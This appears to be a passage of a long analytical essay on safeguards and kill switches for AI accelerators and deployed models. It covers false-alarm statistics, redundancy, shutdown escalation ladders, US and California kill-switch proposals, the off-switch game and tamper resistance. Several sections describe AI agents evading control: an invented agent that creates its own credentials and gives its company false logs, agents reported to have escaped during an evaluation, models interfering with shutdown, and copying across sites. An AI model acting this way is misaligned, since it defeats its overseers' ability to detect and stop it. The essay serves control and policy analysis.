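Nuclear weapons have the same problem in its most serious form. The political scientist Peter Feaver described it to the US Senate as the "always/never dilemma" (Feaver 2017). According to War on the Rocks, the weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. Deterrence requires high assurance that the country can use its weapons even after a surprise attack. A coded lock, such as a permissive action link, helps prevent unauthorised use but could also block a legitimate launch if the code didn't arrive.

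The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes the two errors a president could make, which are hesitating when an attack is real and launching missiles that nobody can recall when the warning is false. Both errors are more likely under time pressure and when the president believes the only choices are to launch immediately or do nothing. The article proposes a third option, deciding while under attack. Controllers of computers already have a middle option, because they can lock a machine now and decide later whether to erase it.

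### Eighty-eight false trips a year

If an hourly check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a single accelerator would trip falsely about once every 114 years. In a hall of 10,000, false trips are routine:

false trips a year = machines × checks a year × chance of a false alarm per check

10,000 × 8,760 × 0.000001 = 87.6

This assumes that every check has the same chance of a false alarm. The average is right even if the alarms are not independent, but in that case many may come on the same day.

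The cost depends on what a trip does. If each trip paused an accelerator for two hours, the operator would lose 176 accelerator-hours a year, worth $352 at the earlier price of $2 an hour. If each trip erased a device key that nobody could restore, the operator would lose 88 accelerators a year, worth $2.64 million.

The designer could require two bad hourly readings in a row before the safeguard triggers. If the errors were independent, the chance of a false trigger would fall to one in a trillion per pair of readings. But a failing fan will probably cause the same bad reading an hour later, and the safeguard would also react an hour late to a real intrusion.

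### Emergency power-off buttons

People cause false trips too. Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, which cuts power to the whole site so that firefighters can work safely. *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) reports figures that the consultant Richard Sawyer collected from makers of uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that keep servers running when the mains fails. One maker recorded 20 incidents involving the button between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13% of all failures of its systems. Another found that the button accounted for 26% of failures due to human error.

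A delivery person trying to open a door at a financial institution managing $3 trillion pressed the red power-off button instead of the grey door button next to it. This mistake is common enough that IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) tells staff to learn the difference between the two buttons. It also says the US electrical code has allowed the power-off button to be outside the computer room since 2011.

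Later figures are less useful. In Ponemon Institute's *Data Center Outages*, a 2010 survey, 51% of respondents who had outages named "accidental EPO/human error" as a cause, and EC&M's *Ponemon Survey Finds Data Center Outages Still an Issue* gives 48% for 2013. Both surveys counted accidental presses of the button together with all other human error. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that fire suppression systems' share of outages rose by six percentage points in a year, possibly in part because of accidental activation, but the latest figure comes from only 96 responses, so six points is about six outages.

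A missing button cover can be enough to cause an accidental shutdown. In August 2021, the New York subway shut down for five hours after someone pressed an uncovered power-off button in its control centre, according to Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Failed Because Someone Pushed the Wrong Button*. Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* adds that power took longer to restore because of weaknesses in how the maintenance staff were organised.

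Sawyer recommended fitting the button with an alarmed cover and requiring several deliberate steps to activate it. He also suggested separate buttons for the power distribution units, the cooling and the battery supply. Similarly, the console that the controller uses to lock accelerators could show how many machines a command will affect and require confirmation. Each extra step prevents some accidental activations but delays the response to a real emergency.

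### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 accelerators have been diverted. A test flags 95% of the diverted accelerators and 1% of the others.

correct flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false flags: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of flags that are correct: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

A flag from this test will be right less than 95% of the time because so few machines were diverted. Many people overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the same problem makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for systems that look for intruders on computer networks. In the earlier version (1999), Axelsson concluded that such a system might need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000.

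False flags are also the limiting factor in the hall. Catching every diverted machine would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while reducing false flags to 0.1% of honest machines would raise it to 49%.

The share of flags that are correct depends just as much on the number of diverted machines. With 500 diverted instead of 10, about 83% of the flags would be correct. The controller doesn't know in advance how many machines are diverted, so it cannot tell from the test's error rates alone how far to trust a flag. It could estimate the number by inspecting machines at random.

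A flag should therefore start an inquiry instead of a wipe. Permanently disabling all 109 flagged accelerators would destroy about 100 that were flagged in error, worth $3 million in total, to stop the nine or ten flagged correctly. An inspector who spent five minutes on each could look for all 109 in about nine hours.

A second test with the same error rates would also help. It would flag about nine of the diverted machines again but only one of the honest ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. If a slow network connection delayed an honest machine's reply, repeating the same timing test would probably flag it again.

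Too many false alarms can also cause failures on demand, because people start to ignore them, as UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* warns.

### Hidden faults

A safeguard usually fails on demand because of a fault that nobody has noticed. The sauna area of a German hotel had a chlorine alarm that warned the operators by email. When Microsoft's email service had an outage, the warnings did not get through and 15 guests suffered chlorine poisoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft 365 outage leads to chlorine gas poisoning of 15 hotel guests*.

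For a guard that someone tests regularly, engineers estimate the average probability of failure on demand from the rate of hidden faults, λ, and the time between tests, τ:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ ÷ 2

If a guard develops one hidden fault per million hours and technicians test it once a year, the result is:

0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

The formula divides by two because a fault can start at any time between tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. The guard would fail about once in 228 demands. With one guard on each accelerator, about 44 of the 10,000 guards would have undetected faults at any given time, on average. Monthly tests would reduce that to about four.

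The calculation assumes that the fault rate is constant, that each test finds every hidden fault, that repairs are immediate, and that the demand comes at a random moment. The second assumption is doubtful for a safeguard that destroys something, because technicians can check the sensor and the wiring every year but can't blow an accelerator's fuses to test them. If the yearly test missed 10% of the faults, and these remained until someone replaced the guard after five years, the average probability of failure would be 0.0061, about 40% higher.

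### A second guard

Suppose each accelerator gets a second guard with the same fault rate, and either guard can stop the machine. If their faults are independent, both must be broken at once for the safeguard to fail:

(λτ)² ÷ 3 = 0.00876² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.000026

This is about 170 times better than one guard. Squaring the earlier result would mean dividing by four, which is slightly too optimistic because both guards are most likely to be broken late in the year, just before their tests. *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, university slides by Lundteigen and Rausand on an international safety standard, gives the average time that both guards are down together as a third of the test interval.

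In practice, one fault can disable both guards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The guards may share a battery, a software error or a technician who wires both of them wrongly. If a fraction β of the faults is shared, the formula in exida's *Frequently Asked Question*, from a safety-engineering company, gives:

((1 − β)λτ)² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

With β at 10%, the independent part is 0.000021 and the shared part is 0.000438. The total is 0.00046, only about ten times better than one guard. Shared faults account for 95% of the remaining risk.

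A third guard would barely help, because it would have the same shared faults. The improvement over a single guard could not exceed tenfold, however many guards the designer added. But halving the shared faults to 5% would make two guards about 18 times better than one.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of a part's failure from the coupling factors that make other parts fail with it. Designers often cannot predict the root cause, but they can remove coupling factors, for example by buying the two guards from different manufacturers and having different technicians install them. The value of β is usually a judgement, so a buyer shown a calculated 170-fold improvement should ask for evidence that the guards are independent.

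### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled copies of its Falcon sensor around the world. The sensor is a program that monitors Windows computers for attacks. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers crashed and kept restarting.

Part of the new software expected 21 inputs, but CrowdStrike's sensor supplied only 20. Cybersecurity News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* says tests missed the mismatch partly because early versions accepted any value for the 21st. About 99% of the sensors were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

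The coupling factor was that many computers received the same update at nearly the same time. A company whose backup server ran the same software would have lost both servers. Near Kuala Lumpur, independent faults would leave about 44 guards broken at a typical moment, while one bad update could break all 10,000. The controller could update 100 accelerators first and wait a day before updating the rest. That would leave the other 9,900 without a security fix for another day, which usually adds little risk.

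Many machines can also stop at once when protective equipment works correctly. On 26 February 2026, a short circuit in the cables supplying a cooling system at the AI cloud company Nebius triggered a protective breaker. The breaker prevented damage but briefly cut power to some servers, which all restarted together. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) reports that the recovery systems were too slow for so many restarts, and that customers were affected for up to 22 hours. Operators of a controller that can lock thousands of accelerators at once should also practise releasing that many together.

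### Voting

When either of two guards can stop a machine, false trips are almost twice as frequent as with one guard. Requiring both to trip prevents most false stops but doubles the chance of a failure on demand, because one broken guard is enough to prevent the stop. Many industrial systems use three guards and stop the machine when any two trip.

The table applies these rules to the hall, using the earlier fault rate and yearly tests, and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at each hourly check. It assumes that the guards share 10% of both kinds of error.

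| Rule for tripping | Probability of failure on demand | False trips a year in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 0.0044 | 88 |
| Either of two guards | 0.00046 | 166 |
| Both of two guards | 0.0083 | 9 |
| Any two of three guards | 0.0005 | 9 |

Two-of-three voting is nearly as reliable on demand as the either-of-two rule and has far fewer false trips. Shared errors cause almost all of the nine remaining false trips. Two-of-three voting requires a third guard on each of 10,000 accelerators.

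GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that two-of-three voting tolerates one faulty guard, whether it signals a trip wrongly or can't signal one at all. If one guard wrongly signals a trip, a signal from either of the others will trip the system. If one guard can no longer signal, both of the others must signal to cause a trip. The system still works in both cases, but with less margin, so someone needs to find and repair the faulty guard. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* notes that the usual formulas for false trips assume that an alarm reveals any guard stuck in the tripped state.

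That assumption has been wrong at nuclear plants. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 383 unplanned shutdowns of American reactors between January 2007 and July 2012. In 96 of them, it appeared that a better system or procedure might have prevented the shutdown. Reactor protection systems, which shut the reactor down in an emergency, caused 16 of the 96, 15 of them during testing or maintenance.

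Reactor shutdown systems usually require two of three or two of four measuring channels to agree before shutting the reactor down. To test one channel, technicians often set it to "tripped", and then a signal from one other channel is enough to cause a shutdown. In 2009, a momentary spike on a second channel shut down a reactor at Braidwood in Illinois this way. Investigators never found the cause of the spike and blamed the design. At River Bend in Louisiana, a screw that had probably been loose since construction left half the shutdown logic for one group of control rods tripped without anyone noticing. In 2007, a routine test tripped the other half.

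Plants can reduce such trips by bypassing a channel during its test, but this leaves fewer channels to detect a real emergency. Quinn and colleagues suggest that plants may be able to test much less often. In the hall near Kuala Lumpur, testing the guards every two years instead of every year would double the probability of failure on demand from 0.0044 to 0.0088. They also suggest an automatic warning when half the logic has already tripped, which avoids this trade-off.

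American reactors now trip less often. The 383 shutdowns averaged about 70 a year, while Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, counted 41 events in 2022, using a somewhat different definition. Most of the 41 belonged to a broad category that includes false trips, so the count doesn't show how many were false.

### Alert, restrict, lock, erase

The controller can calculate how sure it should be before acting. If *p* is the probability that a flagged machine has really been diverted, *B* is the benefit of acting against a diverted machine, and *C* is the cost of acting against an honest one, then acting is worthwhile when:

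*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

Suppose the US government values stopping one diverted accelerator at $100,000. Locking an honest accelerator for three days costs the operator $144, at $2 an hour, so a lock is justified if the probability of diversion is above 0.14%. Permanently disabling an honest accelerator costs $30,000, so that probability would have to be above 23%. A flag that is right 9% of the time could therefore justify a lock but not permanent disablement.

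The $144 figure applies only if a spare accelerator can take over. A lock that halted a training run across the whole hall for three days would cost $1.44 million, and the controller would need to be about 94% sure of tampering before locking. The first response should therefore cost almost nothing, even when a lock looks cheap.

If an accelerator replied too slowly to a location check, the controller could first send an alert and ask for another reply. If that reply was also late, the controller could restrict the accelerator's connections to other chips. It could lock the accelerator if an inspector failed to find it. It should erase the device key or blow the fuses only on much stronger evidence, such as a broken enclosure or a confirmed sighting in a prohibited country. Once the lock has stopped the accelerator, destroying it adds little benefit unless someone is likely to break the lock.

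*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar compromise for network security. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so the paper suggests "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

The system should respond immediately when the harm is immediate and someone can reverse the response. For example, if there is a hole in the mesh around the key to the developer's model, the system should erase the key without trying milder steps first, because the developer can send the model again.

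### Random faults and deliberate attacks

These failure rates describe accidents, which happen independently of whether the guard is working. An attacker can choose to act just before the yearly test, when the probability that a guard is broken is about 0.0088, twice the average. An operator who could tell which 44 guards were broken could target only those.

Independence between safeguards also protects much less against an attacker than against random faults. Two unrelated safeguards are very unlikely to fail from wear in the same week, but an attacker can work on one and then the other. Multiplying their random fault rates doesn't measure how difficult that would be.

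Detection rates have a similar weakness. According to ldklab, a set of lecture slides on detecting attacks, an attacker may control what the detector sees. A test that caught 95% of past diversions may catch a much smaller share once operators learn what it measures. The controller could estimate this share by having trained testers try to avoid detection, but the result would apply only to attackers with similar skills and knowledge.

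Records of accidental button presses include some deliberate ones. On 15 April 2007, a disgruntled technician pressed the emergency power-off button at the data centre that controls California's electricity grid, and the FBI called it sabotage. Officials said the outage could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours instead of late on a Sunday night. A cover and a confirmation step would prevent many accidental presses but would hardly slow down someone who meant to press the button.

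## Stopping an AI system that runs in many places

A safeguard that reliably stops one machine may do little to stop an AI model, because a model is a file that many machines can run at once. The developer's 500 GB model fits in the memory of one server with eight 80 GB accelerators. The hall near Kuala Lumpur has 1,250 such servers, so one working copy would use 0.08% of them.

Large online services recover from failures automatically. If a server stops responding, software redirects its traffic to another server and starts a replacement. The software responds to an emergency shutdown the same way, so someone has to turn off automatic recovery before stopping the servers.

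If the model runs in 20 data centres and a shutdown order has a 99% chance of working at each, the chance that it works at all 20 is about 82% (0.99²⁰). One surviving copy is enough to restart the system. Copying the model to a new server takes less than seven minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 GB a second.

### Who holds each switch

In November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues described several levels at which someone could stop an AI system, from the hardware and buildings a model needs to the software and communications that let it act. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may not be the company that developed the model. The table applies this idea to the hall near Kuala Lumpur.

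| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who holds the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one accelerator | Lock all 10,000 | The operator, or whoever issues the chips' licences |
| Power | Switch off one rack | Cut the supply to the hall | The operator inside the building, the electricity company outside it |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect the hall from the internet | The operator and its network providers |
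| Model | Suspend one customer's account | Stop every hosted copy | The developer and any cloud company that hosts the model |

The best way to stop an AI system depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a model through an ordinary account, the developer can block that account or internet address with little effect on other customers. If an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, several owners may have to act together and will probably disrupt lawful work.

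Whoever orders a shutdown therefore needs to know where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to contact them. Feldgoise and colleagues add that someone must then verify that the action worked. An American official dealing with an AI agent running near Kuala Lumpur might need to reach the night-shift manager at a Malaysian operator, who has no obligation to respond.

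### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 paper from Brown University by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, arranges the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
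| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
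| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized company licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments described as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version.

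They deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system because it poses a harder legal problem. Officials might quickly set aside legal obstacles if a system threatened civilisation, but they would have to stop a moderately dangerous one through normal procedures.

False logs could be a common cause of failure for every step of the ladder, because nobody orders a shutdown without knowing that something is wrong. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that a capable system might persuade, deceive or coerce the people in charge. An adversarial system would try to cause several failures at once.

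### When the grid connection fails

Data centres have batteries and generators in case of a power cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. It would also have kept them running if a government had cut the connection to stop them.

If the hall near Kuala Lumpur had enough backup fuel for 48 hours, its accelerators could run for another 480,000 accelerator-hours after the grid connection was cut. A fuel delivery would extend that. An emergency power-off button inside the building can cut the backup supply too, but someone has to get in and press it.

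Finding the building where an AI system is running could take longer than cutting its power. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it. A server with eight H100 accelerators draws about 5.6 kilowatts at their rated power, too little to notice on a data centre's electricity bill.

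Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut a system's power quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, with the power grid as a weak fallback. The analysis covers only facilities in the United States. To shut down a system in Malaysia, for example, American officials would also need another government's help.

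The paper assumes that the agent can't quickly move elsewhere. If it can copy itself to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power at one site is unlikely to stop it.

### Where chip-level safeguards would help

Safeguards inside the accelerators would be most useful for shutting down a facility whose operator won't cooperate. An accelerator with an expiring licence stops unless it receives a signed renewal, even if the facility has its own generator. But with 30-day licences renewed five days early, the accelerators would run for another 17.5 days on average after renewals ended, which is far too long if an AI agent is breaking into hospital computer systems.

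Licences that expire after one hour would stop accelerators fast enough for some emergencies, but 10,000 accelerators would need 240,000 renewals a day. A signed stop command is more practical for machines that are still connected.

A guard on the data path could make network disconnection more effective by blocking an accelerator's traffic directly. The government would then not have to reach every network company, but the guard would still need to receive the order.

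Encryption could make it easier to shut down the model itself. If its weights were readable only inside protected accelerators, and those accelerators needed a fresh key from the developer to load them, the developer could withhold the key to prevent any copy from loading, including copies in other companies' data centres. This would not stop a copy already decrypted in an accelerator's memory.

Location checks could help investigators find the hardware, but they don't show which model it is running. Attestation could provide a fingerprint of the model. But adapting a model changes its weights and therefore its fingerprint, so a list of known models' fingerprints would not have identified the agent in the Brown example.

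Chip safeguards do little about stolen credentials, which an agent can use from any computer. Even if 90% of the world's accelerators had such safeguards, an agent that needed only eight accelerators could look for them among the other 10%.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A cooperating developer can shut down the models it hosts. In June 2026, an order led Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic carried out the shutdown itself, so the case is weak evidence about what a government could do if a developer refused or had lost control of copies of its model.

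The main federal proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would require developers to be ready for such orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The 13 July draft covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

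These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, including a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

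- Someone or something sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction.
- The AI system's unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill's exception for testing could cause disputes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. Officials could argue that the exception stopped applying when the agents escaped, but clearer wording would settle the question in advance.

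After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence. Preserving the weights helps investigators, but it leaves a copy that someone could restart.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

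Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not afford to ignore an order for long. The threat is much weaker for a company with $40 billion in revenue, because the larger fine would be about 18% of its daily revenue, but the government could also ask a court to intervene.

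In the Brown example, the mid-sized company operating the agent would probably earn too little to meet the law's revenue threshold. The developer might be covered but would have no control over the agent. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule, which might close this gap, but probably not during an emergency.

### Supporters and critics

Lieu argues in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that the federal government needs clear authority to shut down rogue models. Moran says that keeping the ability to shut them down is a matter of stewardship. Their strongest practical argument is that a company should build and test its shutdown procedure before an emergency, when mistakes do less harm.

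TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the objection that businesses and public services may depend on a model that the government suddenly orders offline. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, along with milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. Moving users to an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

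Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals leave unclear who should order a shutdown, what it should cover and when it is justified. Colgan and colleagues, by contrast, think current proposals pay too much attention to who decides and too little to carrying out the decision. Both criticisms can be right, since the Kill Switch Act names the official who decides but leaves broad terms such as "loss of control" open to interpretation and relies on the developer being able to reach every copy.

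Other proposals include the AI Emergency Button bills. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some kill-switch proposals would both require companies to have a switch and let officials order a shutdown. The authority to order a shutdown is separate from the ability to carry one out, and either can exist without the other.

### California's search for a switch that works

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. It told a state agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether the law should require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that this revived part of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

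When he signed California's executive order on AI safeguards, Governor Newsom said a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. Under the recommendations, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the shutdown order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the shutdown order.

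Saxena explains in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the system. Unlike the federal draft, the recommendations would let officials act before an incident occurs. Acting early could prevent harm, but officials would be relying on a prediction, which makes a mistaken shutdown more likely.

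Developers would also have to prepare procedures with their cloud companies for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent organisations would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The report acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable.

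Verifying a switch is expensive if every test interrupts a real service. For the same confidence as in the fuse tests, a verifier would need about 300 successful shutdowns in a row. If each shutdown lasted an hour and the service earned $500 million a year, the tests would cost about $17 million in lost revenue. Testing one site at a time would be cheaper, but it could miss a fault that appears only when every site stops together.

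The verifiers' independence also matters. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. Card-terminal manufacturers created a similar conflict by choosing and paying their own laboratories. The recommendations suggest that the state could assign the auditors instead. They would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

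None of this is law yet. Newsom's administration has drafted legislation, and on 1 December he said he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing for it. The new legislature meets on 7 December. Any special session would probably be up to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

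### A system that can influence its own switch

Unlike an ordinary machine, an AI system that pursues a goal might prefer to stay on, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. In experiments, some language models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) examines when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, the system's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

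Suppose the system thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The human knows which is true and would stop the action if it were harmful. The expected values are:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

drop the action: 0

let the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for the human's decision is best because the human allows the good action and prevents the bad one. This result follows from the system's uncertainty and the human's better information and doesn't require obedience, so a system designed this way would have an incentive to keep its switch working.

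The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 4.6 instead of 6. At an error rate of about 43%, waiting is worth nothing, so the system does just as well by dropping the action without asking.

Overconfidence is more dangerous. If the system were 99% sure that the action was good, it would estimate that acting immediately was worth 9.7 and that waiting for a human who was wrong 10% of the time was worth about 8.9, so it would act. If the true chance were still 60%, the action would be worth −2, and the system would have bypassed the human when human judgement was most useful.

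The result also fails if the system has a goal of its own. Suppose it gains 10 from the action whether or not the human benefits. The human allows the action only 60% of the time, so waiting is worth 6 to the system, while disabling the switch is worth 10. The system could also get 10 by leaving the switch alone and deceiving the human into always approving. The false logs in the Brown example would have this effect, and the human's expected value would fall from 6 to −2.

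The simple game also leaves out the time it takes to ask people. If a system referred 1,000 decisions a day to people who needed five minutes for each, they would spend about 83 hours a day answering. An operator would soon be tempted to approve decisions automatically, and the human would then lack the better information that made waiting worthwhile.

Moving the switch to separate hardware makes it harder for the system to disable, but doesn't stop the system from influencing the people who operate the switch. With an expiring licence, a system trying to keep running would have to persuade someone to renew the licence. Requiring signatures from several organisations would make that harder, unless they all relied on logs the system could alter.

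## Judging whether a safeguard would hold against its holder

A licence or an off switch restrains an operator only as long as the operator can't remove it from the machine. In their 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance*, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn of Cambridge University warned that people trusted tamper resistance too much. They saw the critical question as whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. If the opponent can't, fairly simple measures may be enough. Banks used a security module that a dishonest service engineer could have defeated in two visits, but they accepted the risk because they kept the module under observation and controlled the visits.

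Safeguards had a poor record against an opponent who was alone with the device. Kuhn broke a processor that a European signals agency called the most secure on general sale. He did it in less than three months in a student laboratory with about $300 of special equipment, so he was only a clever outsider on IBM's scale of attackers. After reading a draft of the paper, a senior agency official confirmed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay".

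### The argument from possession

Anderson and Kuhn were writing mainly about smartcards and other small security chips, but their warning suggests a general argument against safeguards on any computer that the controller doesn't guard:

1. The holder has the machine, as much time as they want, and spare units to practise on.
2. Every protection has some flaw.
3. A flaw that works on one unit works on every identical unit.
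4. So the holder will eventually defeat the safeguard on all of them.

The conclusion follows if the holder is skilled and patient enough to find the flaw. But it doesn't establish how long that would take, what it would cost or whether the controller would notice, and a safeguard that eventually fails may still have served its purpose.

### Possession and spare units

The holder has the machine. Anderson (2001), in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, a talk on the modules that banks use, observes that people use tamper resistance "precisely where there is mutual mistrust". A controller who could post a guard beside the machine would need the safeguard much less.

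The supply of spare units is easier to limit, though attackers may need very few. Anderson and Kuhn describe how a Cambridge laboratory worked out the layout of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and say that such work usually takes about six chips. Six of the 10,000 accelerators in the hall near Kuala Lumpur would cost $180,000. Attackers would probably need more than six, because a modern accelerator is far more complex than an 80386, but a limit on spare units is still more useful against a customer with eight accelerators than against an operator with 10,000.

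Practice also helps less when only one module holds the secret. The operator can rehearse on ordinary units, but the real attempt has to be on a module that contains the developer's key, and a failure erases that key. If the rehearsed attack works 20% of the time, an operator with one such module has a 20% chance of getting the key. If ten servers each hold a copy, the chance rises to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), because every copy allows another attempt.

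The same attack would be a poor way to unlock the whole hall, since it would unlock 2,000 accelerators and disable 8,000. An attacker who needs only one success can tolerate much greater losses. According to Anderson and Kuhn, the designers of nuclear weapons assumed that a government that stole a shipment of bombs would sacrifice some of them to get one working.

### Does every protection have a flaw?

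The history of smartcards mostly supports the second premise. In the 2001 edition of his textbook, Anderson wrote that no technology he knew of could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. By the second edition, pay-television companies and banks had improved their cards enough that an attack could take a year, cost more than $1 million and still fail. In 2019, he thought attackers were catching up again, and expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps to thousands.

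IBM's 4758 is the best counterexample. Anderson and his students tried hard to defeat its hardware between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way. They did find that the banking software most customers ran on it would reveal PINs or keys when sent certain sequences of commands. One university team's failure doesn't prove that the enclosure had no flaw, but it is better evidence than a certificate alone. The premise therefore seems safer as a claim about whole systems than about each of their parts.

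Even a good design can weaken with age. Anderson advised the chip manufacturer Actel on a design in 2001, and the team included defences against the attacks it knew about. A colleague of his later read out the chip's secret key by a method that nobody had used against such chips at the time. An accelerator installed next year will face the attack methods of the early 2030s, and its manufacturer can update the firmware but not the circuits.

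In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from the servers' processors. The manufacturers responded that they had not designed the products to resist such physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own building, but it excludes the main threat to a controlled computer. Ansari cites a RAND report that found the H100's security features do not protect the accelerator itself from physical attack.

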